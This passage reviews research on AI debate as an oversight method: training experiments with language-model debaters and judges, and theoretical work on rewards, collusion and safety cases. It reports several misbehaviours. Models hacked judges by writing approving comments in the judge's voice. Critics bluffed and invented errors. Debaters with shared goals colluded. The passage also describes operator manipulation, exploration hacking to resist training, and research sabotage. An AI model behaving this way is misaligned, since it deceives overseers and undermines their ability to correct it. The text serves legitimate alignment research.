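Guan and Hou say that the debaters converged to degenerate strategies, which either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The training measures support the second description better. The prover barely changed during training, so it is unlikely to have learned to exploit anything, and its occasional positive rewards look like chance.

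Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, not just to scale. The larger models also failed, which is some evidence for this, but those runs were short, and eight billion parameters is still small. They list model size and computing power among the study's limitations. They also used shallow debates and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

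The rewards also differed from those in the theorem. The estimator learned from an oracle's label for each subclaim, whereas in the original design it is rewarded for being consistent and the judge checks only the last claim. In real oversight, nobody would have all those labels. The estimator improved little even with this extra help, which suggests that estimating the truth of loosely worded subclaims is hard for small models. The poor subclaims probably made learning harder, because the oracle's labels for them were noisy too. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the original rewards would favour honesty in models that could write sensible subclaims and estimate their probabilities.

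Guan and Hou suggest building up to that question in stages. They would first make the oracle's labels reliable and collect a set of coherent subclaims, then train the estimator on those before training it jointly with a prover. They would test it on long arguments with hidden flaws only once joint training was stable.

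## What language models learned when trained to win debates

A reward that favours honest argument in theory helps little if training doesn't find the honest strategy. Until 2026, researchers in most debate experiments assigned the debaters answers to defend and tested whether stronger debaters made the judge more accurate.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked whether each quotation was genuine. To make the debaters more persuasive without changing their weights, the researchers generated several versions of each argument (16 in the main tests) and kept the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most convincing.

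AI judges chose the right answer in 76% of these debates, and human judges did so in 88%. When judges heard from a single consultant instead, AI judges were right 54% of the time and humans 78%. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Debaters also won more often when they had the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive.

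Early attempts to train debaters had weaker results. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to argue for both answers to questions of the same kind. The models became more persuasive, but the judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a clearer gain. Training a small Llama model to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points and nearly doubled the number of quoted words in the debater's speeches. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, since the judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases where it read side-by-side arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's.

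These experiments couldn't show whether a reward for winning leads a model to give true answers. Half the debaters had to defend a wrong answer, and training could not make them switch. The researchers measured the judge's accuracy, whereas a developer who trains on debate mainly wants the model's own answers to improve. The judges lacked access to the text rather than ability, and quotations checked against the text gave the honest side help that it wouldn't have on many other questions. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

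### The Google DeepMind experiment

In the mathematics experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, the proposer chose its own answer and the judge's votes set the reward. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker system oversaw a stronger one for most of the training.

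Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two kinds of one-player training. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, the reward came from the answer key, which gave a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

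Debate therefore closed this share of the gap between the judge and the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% is less certain than the ranking. Kenton and colleagues ran debate four times, with different word limits and prompts, and the one-player version with the judge three times, but they trained on the answer key only once. The share would be 37% if that run had peaked a point higher and 57% if a point lower. They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

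### Why holding the peak matters more

Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many training steps.

This difference matters more than the two points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks. The developer sees only the reward, and in the one-player runs there was no sign in the reward that accuracy had begun to fall, so a developer could get the 72.63% only by luck. Training for too long does much less harm with debate.

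To follow what was happening to the judge, Kenton and colleagues used a measure called the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects. FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. The measure is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct both early and late in training, but the model learns to make its wrong solutions convincing:

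| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The model earns a third more reward without solving any more problems. The coefficient fell steadily in the real one-player runs but stayed stable for much longer in the debate runs.

The one-player model had learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and sometimes declare a problem flawed. It also added approving comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

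One problem from late in this training concerns a secretary and nine numbered letters. The boss puts the letters on a pile one at a time, and the secretary types whichever is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters. The model answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or the boss may deliver it later, so the correct answer is 704. The model repeatedly praised the clarity of its solution, and the judge accepted the false assumption.

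Habits like these may spread easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems. The model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, but the gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdict. They suggest that a model can exploit a weakness in the judge on any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a model could learn a habit from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

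Simpler remedies did not help. When the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. Making the model divide its solution into short numbered steps lowered the peak and steepened the decline.

Debate took longer to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. To find out when the players stopped improving, they paired proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to improve for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. They found no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies, but they paired only versions close together in training, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

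### A critic that attacks correct answers

The critic's prompt had two versions. One instructed it to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, and the other instructed it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. By the end of training, the critic behaved the same way under both, because attacking earned more reward than conceding.

Many of the critic's objections were sound. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression containing three positive numbers, and its answer relied on a value that no three positive numbers can produce. The critic explained this within its 100-word limit, and the judge rejected the solution. When the critic had no such error to report, it tended to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers were meant to be real or complex. These complaints sometimes earned part of the reward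 but rarely won a majority of the votes.

In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. When the critic always wins, the proposer gets almost no reward whether its solution is right or wrong, so it has nothing to learn from.

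Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward for longer ones. At 150 words, the critic used more aggressive and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

They think the critic's advantage comes partly from replying second. The critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer must write a solution that can survive any attack. They welcome this to some extent, because it forces the proposer to be very convincing. A word limit can stop the critic from overwhelming the judge, but it can also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. They believe that debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default, unless the rules restrict the players.

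The main result therefore depends on a rule that is not part of the reward formula. The researchers could also see when accuracy collapsed because they had an answer key. A developer without one would need another reason to suspect a problem, such as the critic winning nearly every debate.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer work through most problems itself, so it had to rely more on what the players wrote.

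Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting the proposer answer the critique slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer was almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The judge's reliability started lower but declined at about the same rate, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate may matter more than the level for keeping the proposer accurate.

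The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. It also made no difference in the debates Elasky and colleagues ran with models that weren't trained to debate, where the more successful judges usually checked the critic's claims themselves. A rebuttal may help only when the judge can't check those claims.

The researchers had hoped for better arguments. Without a rebuttal from the proposer, the critic mostly bluffed, often misreporting what was in the solution, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it too became accusatory and emphatic. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these exchanges, perhaps because the proposer could contradict the critic's bluffs.

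### Players told to mislead

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. At first it did so, often clumsily, and sometimes revealed its instructions. As training continued, it stopped following them and solved the problems instead. Its accuracy started much lower than usual but eventually reached about the same peak.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. If so, the truth had an advantage on these problems. But the same thing happened without a critic, and in those runs the model later exploited the judge. The advantage may therefore last only until the model learns the judge's weaknesses.

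With the weakened judge, the researchers also prompted both players to mislead. They told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion by condemning correct solutions and defending wrong ones. The critic invented errors throughout training. Little discouraged this, because the instruction and the reward both favoured attacking correct solutions. The judge became less reliable, but the proposer improved about as much as in ordinary debate.

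Prompting a model to give wrong answers is an easy test of whether training can remove dishonest behaviour, because the model was not inclined to give them before the prompt. A model that learned to mislead in earlier training might be harder to change.

### A critic that made the judge worse

In a smaller experiment from 2026, the proposer also improved, but the judge became much less reliable. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The judge was either a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model. In the shorter debates, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. The longer debates added an answer from the proposer and a final reply from the critic.

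With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate produced a more accurate proposer than training without a critic, but a less accurate one than training on the answer key. The Qwen judge was nearly perfect at the start, and all the methods did about equally well with it.

In the longer debates, however, the judges rejected more and more correct solutions. The Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, while the Qwen judge got worse more slowly. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed with the proposer at first and turned against the solution in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

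The researchers blame two features of the rules. First, the critic gains whenever the judge rejects the solution and gets no reward for being honest. Second, the critic has the last word. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, and having both players make their final statements at the same time.

Simultaneous statements would stop the critic from answering the proposer's last argument when the proposer can no longer reply. But the critic could still save a new accusation for its final statement, unless the judge disregarded points raised that late. The penalty for spurious criticisms has a more basic problem, because someone has to decide which criticisms are spurious. If the judge decides, a critic that can make a false objection look valid can probably avoid the penalty, and the proposer has a reason to call every objection spurious.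 The researchers are unsure whether such changes would make the rules robust or whether subtler problems would keep appearing.

Their results come from a single random seed, and they put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the one-player version. They also limited each output, including the private reasoning, to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Kenton and colleagues think the limit was set because the model could already solve most of the problems. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to reason briefly.

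### Choosing the best of many arguments

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, asked in 2026 whether the critic needs to improve at all. Its researchers used best-of-N selection, which means generating many outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, as a cheaper substitute for training. This still cost about $500 per question, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique.

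Let J(a, c) be the judge's probability that solution a is right after reading critique c. An ordinary critic gives each solution its average J over all the critiques. The strongest possible critic gives it the lowest J. The proposer then picks the solution with the highest resulting score. For example, with three critiques of each solution:

| | Judge's probabilities | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
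| Solution A | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Solution B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.4 |

The proposer picks B against an ordinary critic and A against the strongest one. The stronger critic has improved the choice if the most damaging critique of B found a real error, but may have made the choice worse if that critique only sounded convincing. Arcadia Alignment used less extreme selection, typically the best of 10.

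The main tests covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with an open-weight Qwen model as the judge. Without a critic, selecting the programs the judge rated highest raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critic reduced judge hacking in programming and proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference in any area.

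A rebuttal improved accuracy in programming and the puzzles but reduced it in the proofs. Letting the proposer think longer without a critic helped less than debate did in programming and the puzzles, but more in the proofs.

Results differed between questions more than the average suggests. Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, because the critic could find an input on which the program gave the wrong result. On another question, the critic couldn't find such an input, and selecting its most persuasive attacks made the proposer less accurate. The method is also too noisy to detect small benefits, so Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude that a stronger critic is useless.

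In a follow-up analysis posted below the results, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot, but choosing the most damaging critique added little, except in programming with a rebuttal. Similarly, in the image experiments, averaging the judge's opinion over random evidence did almost as well as debate.

### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
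|---|---|---|---|
| How the critic improved | Training | Training | Selecting damaging critiques |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdict |
| Length of a critique | Up to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Who spoke last | Critic, or proposer after a rebuttal | Critic | Critic, or proposer after a rebuttal |

Kenton and colleagues found that debate kept the judge reliable, but in the Qwen experiment the judge became less reliable. The critics had the same incentive in both experiments, so the difference probably comes from the limits on the critics and the judge's ability. When Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit or weakened the judge, they saw much of the same behaviour as in the Qwen experiment.

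It is less clear why the proposer's accuracy collapsed in their unlimited runs but rose in the Qwen experiment. The Qwen critic may never have dominated so completely, or the researchers may have stopped before accuracy fell.

Speaking order could explain some of the disagreement about longer debates. In the rebuttal runs with the weakened Gemini judge, the extra turn let the proposer respond to false accusations. In the longer Qwen debates, the critic also got an extra turn and used it to make accusations that the proposer couldn't answer.

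The other disagreement is about whether the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment got nearly all the benefit of debate from a critic that never improved. But in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that training against a fixed critic was no better than having no critic, and concluded that the two players have to learn together.

A likely reason is that training can change the proposer more than selection can. Over a long training run, the proposer can learn to rely on what a fixed critic misses. Selection from 50 existing solutions can only find weaknesses that one of those solutions happens to exploit. It also starts over on each question, so it can't develop a habit that works on all of them, like the approving comments in the one-player runs. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation.

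Its critics were also hampered by having no private reasoning. They often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, by which time the judge had reason to doubt them. A critic that could reason privately first might gain more from selection.

Training may also make a model a good enough critic for debate to help. Elasky and colleagues found that, without training, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. At the start of the Google DeepMind experiment, the model was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems, so its early critiques may not have helped much, but they could become more useful as its mathematics improved.

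### Accurate answers from dishonest debates

The Qwen proposer improved even while the judge was rejecting more correct solutions, because training compared attempts at the same problem. The researchers took eight attempts and subtracted their average reward from the reward for each, so that training favoured the better attempts. If a harsh critic lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the effect and leaves the advantage that correct solutions have over wrong ones, or T − F.

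Suppose 75% of a proposer's solutions are correct, and it faces either a harsh critic or no critic and a judge it has learned to fool:

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge right overall | T − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh critic | 30% | 5% | 46% | 25 points |
| No critic | 98% | 95% | 75% | 3 points |

With the harsh critic, the judge is wrong more often than right, but the proposer has a strong incentive to be correct. Without a critic, the judge is right three times as often as it is wrong because most solutions happen to be correct, but being correct hardly affects the proposer's reward. A developer who chose the method with the more accurate judge would therefore train without a critic, and the proposer would learn less.

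Debate training can therefore produce an accurate proposer even when the debate is not honest. But the proposer loses its incentive to be accurate if the critic gets everything rejected, as nearly happened in the runs without word limits.

A critic that isn't trying to deceive can also lead the judge to the right verdict for a false reason. In one of Arcadia Alignment's programming questions, someone starts in the middle of three points in a row, moves at random to a neighbouring point each time, and stops after visiting both ends. A proposed program gave the average number of moves as 6. The winning critique used this case to show that the program was wrong, but gave the correct answer as 4, when it is 5. The judge was right to reject the program, but anyone who learned the answer from the critique would have been misinformed. This does little harm if the developer discards the critiques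 after training, as Kenton and colleagues intend.

Even the proposer's honesty remains uncertain in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a proposer could earn the full reward for a correct answer with a false derivation. Their accuracy measure also checked only the final answer. Late in debate training, the proposer no longer showed the worst habits of the one-player model, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

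In their post, Kenton and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for cheating during training may start to behave badly more generally. They hope debate will prevent this by catching the proposer's cheating. But the same training rewards the model for bluffing whenever it plays the critic. Kenton and colleagues leave it to later work to test how debate training affects deception outside the debate.

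## When a system has goals other than winning

Many different goals can produce the behaviour that training rewards, so a developer's choice of reward doesn't settle which goal the trained system ends up with. A comment on *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* describes a person who rewards a system by pressing a button. During training, a finger always presses the button, the button moves and a current flows. One system may learn to pursue fingers on buttons, and another to pursue the current. Both earn the full reward, and they act differently only when the finger press or the current occurs without the other.

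Buhl and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification, where the reward doesn't match what the developer intended, from goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is right but the system pursues something else in new situations. Reward design for debaters is meant to solve reward misspecification.

A language model may not have goals in the way a person does. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) suggests that an AI's "preferences" can be shorthand for a stable pattern in its choices. In this sense, a system prefers an outcome if it chooses as though it were trying to bring that outcome about. The pattern may change with the prompt.

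The arguments for honest debate assume that a debater seeks the reward and can affect it only by arguing about the question. The truth earns more when T > F, and a sincere probability earns more under a proper scoring rule, but these incentives don't matter to a debater that isn't seeking the reward.

Another comment below the same post points out that an AI with any goal at all might debate well in order to survive. In training, it would look just like a system whose goal is to win. The difference would show only when winning no longer helped it.

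### Winning by other means

Suppose first that a debater wants to win the verdict and will use any means to do so. Michael Cohen worries about this case in *The “AI Debate” Debate*, where a debater tricks its operator into running harmful code. An opponent may make this harder, but the opponent has the same incentive.

For example, suppose each debater would normally win half the time, and an attempt to gain control of the operator succeeds 2% of the time. If only one debater tries, its chance of winning rises slightly:

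0.02 + (0.98 × 0.5) = 0.51

If both debaters try, and at most one can succeed, each is back at 50%. The game is still constant-sum between them, but the operator, who isn't a player, now faces a 4% risk of losing control.

Cohen compares this to two equally good basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides. Their balls often collide above the rim and bounce away. If both keep shooting, a basket is still more likely than no basket, unless the shot is very hard.

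One of Cohen's proposals is to limit how far ahead the debaters look. He defines a system's horizon as the number of future operator replies it considers. He is fairly sure that a system that considers only the next reply would never construct a catastrophically dangerous argument, but such a system is useless if it can print only one word before each reply. Cohen would therefore start with a short horizon and lengthen it until the system just begins to be useful. He warns that the safe length may depend on the topic, and that a debate about stopping other people's dangerous AI could be especially risky.

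A commenter objected that a short horizon gives less protection if the system can write as much as it likes before each reply. The system might write something that gets the operator to leave while another program arranges for the right words to be typed. Cohen answered that he meant a system that prints one word at a time.

His other proposal avoids the question of horizon. The judge sits in a sealed room, and the debate ends when the judge leaves. The judge would have to leave to run a debater's code, and by then the verdict would be fixed, so a debater that wants only the verdict gains nothing by persuading the judge to run it. The proposal doesn't help with a debater that wants something to happen after the debate, because that debater could still benefit from persuading the judge to act after leaving the room.

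Cohen thought researchers could find out later whether people can judge such debates, since a useless debate isn't a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied that the purpose of research now is to learn which approaches might work, so usefulness matters as much as safety.

Christiano also doubted that debate could be safe without being competitive, meaning that its honest answers are about as good as a malicious system's could be. Developers need those answers to catch malicious systems, including the one they are training. If the honest answers are much weaker, developers have to supervise a far smarter AI by themselves. Christiano also thought that if an AI could easily kill its operator to win a debate, somebody else's AI would probably have done comparable harm already. Safety without competitiveness would matter mainly if one project had a very large lead.

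Cohen expected the leading projects to be at least several months ahead, though he became less confident of this during the discussion. He added that a developer might be able to control a system only under careful conditions, in which case precautions such as the sealed room would be worth taking.

Christiano and Cohen disagree most directly about the opponent. Christiano relies on a capable opponent to keep the system being trained from doing harm, while Cohen sees the opponent as a second system that would also take control if it could. In the discussion below his post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Vojtěch Kovařík takes a position closer to Cohen's. He thinks developers can rely on the opponent to expose bad arguments, but have already made a mistake if they need it to block attacks that go beyond words.

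### Rewarding a system with unknown preferences

A debater may also care about something besides winning. Holland and colleagues pointed out that different true arguments can lead to the same correct verdict, so the debater may be able to pursue its other aim without giving up any reward.

Bergemann and colleagues ask what a designer can do about such preferences without knowing what they are. In their simplest example, a system chooses a number a, and the human wants it to equal the correct value θ, which only the system can see. For instance, θ might be the share of a budget that a company ought to spend on computing. The human's loss is

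(a − θ)²

and the system's own loss is

(a − θ − b)²

The number b is the system's bias. If b is 0.3, the system prefers to spend 30 percentage points more of the budget on computing than it should, so without any reward it chooses θ + 0.3.

If the human knows b, they can add a reward of −2ba, so that here the system loses 0.6 for each unit of a. The system's best choice then falls by 0.3, to θ. The human doesn't need to know θ, so they can correct the system's motive even if they can't check its answer. But the human normally doesn't know b.

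**Coupled rewards.** One solution uses two systems that each see θ and make a choice. Each system's reward depends on the difference between the two choices. The human doesn't know either system's bias but does know how the two biases are related. The solution works only if a higher bias in one system means a lower bias in the other.

In the simplest case, the biases are exact opposites, such as 0.3 and −0.3, and the reward formula reduces to a penalty for disagreement. If each system loses 4.5 times the square of the difference, they choose θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03. The human's total loss falls from 0.18 to 0.0018, and a heavier penalty would reduce it further.

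The result depends on how the biases are related. If both are 0.3, the systems agree on θ + 0.3, incur no penalty and stay as biased as before. If they are 0.3 and −0.1, the same penalty leads to θ + 0.12 and θ + 0.08, which are closer together, but the average error is still 0.1. A designer who knew that the biases were related in some other way could use a different formula to calculate both from the size of the disagreement. Bergemann and colleagues leave open what to do when there is no known relation.

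This is a problem for self-play because copies of one model are likely to share the same bias, which a penalty for disagreement can't correct.

In another example, a weaker AI, the monitor, supervises a stronger one, the actor. The monitor can't see θ, but it can see the actor's bias, perhaps by reading the actor's private reasoning. The monitor also has its own bias. Bergemann and colleagues compare three powers that the human could give the monitor. It could approve the actor or replace its choice with a fixed one, it could limit what the actor may choose, or it could set the actor's reward.

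If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the monitor's bias is 0.1, their formulas give these average losses for the human:

| Monitor's power | Actor has no bias | Actor's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or replace | 0 | 0.090 |
| Set limits | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose the reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that chooses the reward can correct a badly biased actor, but only to θ + 0.1, which the monitor itself prefers, so it makes an unbiased actor worse. With these numbers, simple approval is best if fewer than about 9% of actors have the bias, and choosing the reward is best if more than about 12% do.

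Bergemann and colleagues improve on all three by restricting the monitor to a menu of rewards. Each reward exactly cancels one bias the actor might have. It also allows two extreme choices, such as 1.8 and −0.8, that attract the actor only if the monitor has picked the wrong reward.

Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3, but the monitor picks the reward meant for a bias of 0.2. The actor then aims for θ + 0.1, which is what the monitor wants. But when θ is above 0.9, which happens a tenth of the time, that target exceeds 1 and the actor jumps to 1.8 instead. These jumps raise the monitor's average loss to about 0.056. With the correct reward, the actor would choose θ and the monitor's loss would be only 0.01, so the monitor does best by reporting the actor's bias truthfully. The same menu works for any monitor whose bias is less than about 0.18 in either direction.

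This result is strong because neither the human nor the monitor knows the right answer and both AIs are biased. But it depends heavily on the monitor observing the actor's bias exactly. If an honest monitor mistook a bias of 0.30 for 0.29, the actor would make an extreme choice about once in a hundred times. The result also assumes that the human knows a limit on the monitor's bias and how the actor weighs a reward against its own preference, and that rewards cost the human nothing and can be as large as necessary. A debater's goals are unlikely to be described by a single number, and Bergemann and colleagues call their setting "certainly oversimplified".

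In the model, the actor also keeps the same preference while responding to the reward it is offered. Reinforcement learning changes the system itself, so a reward that was right for its bias at the start of training may be wrong later. Bergemann and colleagues note that their framework is static and that a designer may want to revise the rewards after seeing what the system does.

### When both debaters gain by cooperating

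Constant-sum rewards are supposed to stop debaters from helping each other. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík shows how a sensible-looking change can undo this. In the example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's answer. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose a win is worth 1, and the debater would win 50% of the time by staying quiet and 55% of the time by raising the flaw with a judge who isn't confused.

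Staying quiet: 0.50

Raising the flaw, if confusion means a draw: (0.9 × 0.55) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.545

Raising the flaw, if confusion means both lose: 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495

Penalising both sides for an inconclusive debate might make human discussions more productive, but here it gives the debater a reason to hide the flaw. Kovařík also expects problems from rewarding both debaters for good answers. The penalty for disagreement in the coupled-reward example would be even worse, because debaters could avoid it by never objecting.

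When two debaters' rewards always add up to 1, cooperating doesn't change their total. If two copies of a model keep quiet about each other's errors, each gets 0.5 on average, the same as if they had argued. This arrangement is unstable because either copy could expose an error and receive 1 instead of 0.5. If one copy tried this, training would strengthen the habit of exposing errors.

But the rewards add up to 1 only within the debate. Suppose both copies share an outside goal, and leaving an error uncorrected advances that goal enough to be worth 0.6 of reward to each of them. Exposing the error would gain a debater only 0.5, so both stay silent. A developer who doesn't know about the shared goal would still think the game was constant-sum.

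Debaters with different goals can also agree on an outcome. Suppose that pressing the button in the earlier example means debater A has won. A has learned to get the button pressed, while B has learned to stop the current from flowing. Together they can persuade the human to cut the wire and then press the button, which achieves both goals. The commenter who gave this example notes that the debate could work with either goal, as long as both debaters measured victory in the same way.

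The same commenter describes how debaters who disagree about a fact could cooperate. If each is sure of a different value for some physical constant, both will support building a machine that measures the constant and picks the winner based on the result, because each expects to win. Kovařík replied that copies of the same model would rarely disagree like this. Using copies therefore makes such bargains less likely, but it also makes the debaters more likely to share a goal outside the debate.

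In the plan that Buhl and colleagues describe, the judge is a model that simulates the verdicts of human judges. They worry that this model, too, might deliberately misrepresent those verdicts, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Constant-sum rewards for the debaters don't prevent this, because the judge isn't one of the two players. They suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception, but aren't sure the test would be convincing if the judge were very capable.

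Debaters who never cooperate may still be dishonest. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a version of the same plan on a forum, a commenter expected two superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead of explaining difficult truths. One of the researchers was also unsure, but thought recursive debate would help, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and can't hide it among many other claims.

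### From an honest equilibrium to an honest system

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They set out what a developer would have to show, beyond having a good reward, to establish that the system is safe.

In the sketch, an AI agent does research for an AI company in a datacentre with no outside connection. The company sends it a question, lets it work for about 12 hours, receives something like a research paper and then resets the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, and the sketch is written with prover-estimator debate in mind. "Honest" here means that the agent gives correct answers.

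| What the developer has to show | What reward design can supply |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | A game whose equilibrium debaters of realistic size can play, but no assurance that training finds it |
| The system is mostly right in that equilibrium | Much of the argument, if the judges are reliable enough |
| It stays mostly right once in use | A reward for further training |
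| Its remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Nothing |

**Being right in equilibrium.** Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary one in which the debaters make every possible argument and counterargument, and human judges decide every branch. A theorem about the rewards could show that a short debate usually gives the same answer as this exhaustive one.

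It could not show that the exhaustive debate finds the truth. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but shared biases won't. Some true answers may depend on experience that nobody can turn into a chain of reasons. Debaters might also use a word in two senses. One subclaim could call a program "safe" because it passed its tests, and another could use "safe" to mean harmless. A judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice the difference.

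Training may not reach the debate game's equilibrium, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a system tries. Suppose a model would use a decisive counterargument in one debate in a million, and training lasts for 100,000 debates. The counterargument has only about a 10% chance of appearing during training, and if it never appears, raising the reward for it makes no difference.

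A model could cause this deliberately by avoiding strategies it doesn't want training to reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning in this way and concluded that it is a possible failure in sufficiently capable models.

Buhl and colleagues therefore want an exploration guarantee, evidence that the system isn't passing up much reward. One idea is to stop training the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover probably hadn't been relying on an opponent that underperformed. But this test only works if the estimator performs as well as it can, and in self-play the estimator may be the same model as the prover. Another idea is to take many samples from a trusted model to see how much a system should be able to discover.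 Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a reliable guarantee and call this a major gap.

They hope it will be easier to find unclaimed reward than to define and detect scheming. A commenter on the UK AISI version doubted this, because a model might know a password that people could check but that it would never produce by chance in training. To cover such cases, a guarantee would have to ensure that the model reveals anything it knows that people can verify, which the commenter considered almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. A weaker guarantee, for particular failures in less capable models, seemed much more achievable to the commenter.

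A system that behaved well in training may stop doing so in deployment, either because it meets new kinds of questions or because it behaved well only while it was being trained. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the training throughout deployment. Debaters argue over every answer and action, and the developer regularly updates the model using the same reward as before. The system can still do harm between updates, so this works only if a few bad decisions can't do much damage and the judge remains reliable on the new questions.

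Some remaining errors can be tolerated if sabotage would take many more. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage would take 50 bad actions. The agent would take about 10, which is too few. Buhl and colleagues make this argument cautiously, assuming that every error does as much harm as possible.

However, an average can be misleading, because an agent that took 200 bad actions in one run out of twenty and none in the others would also have an error rate of 1%. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for an agent to build up a plan over several runs, but Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

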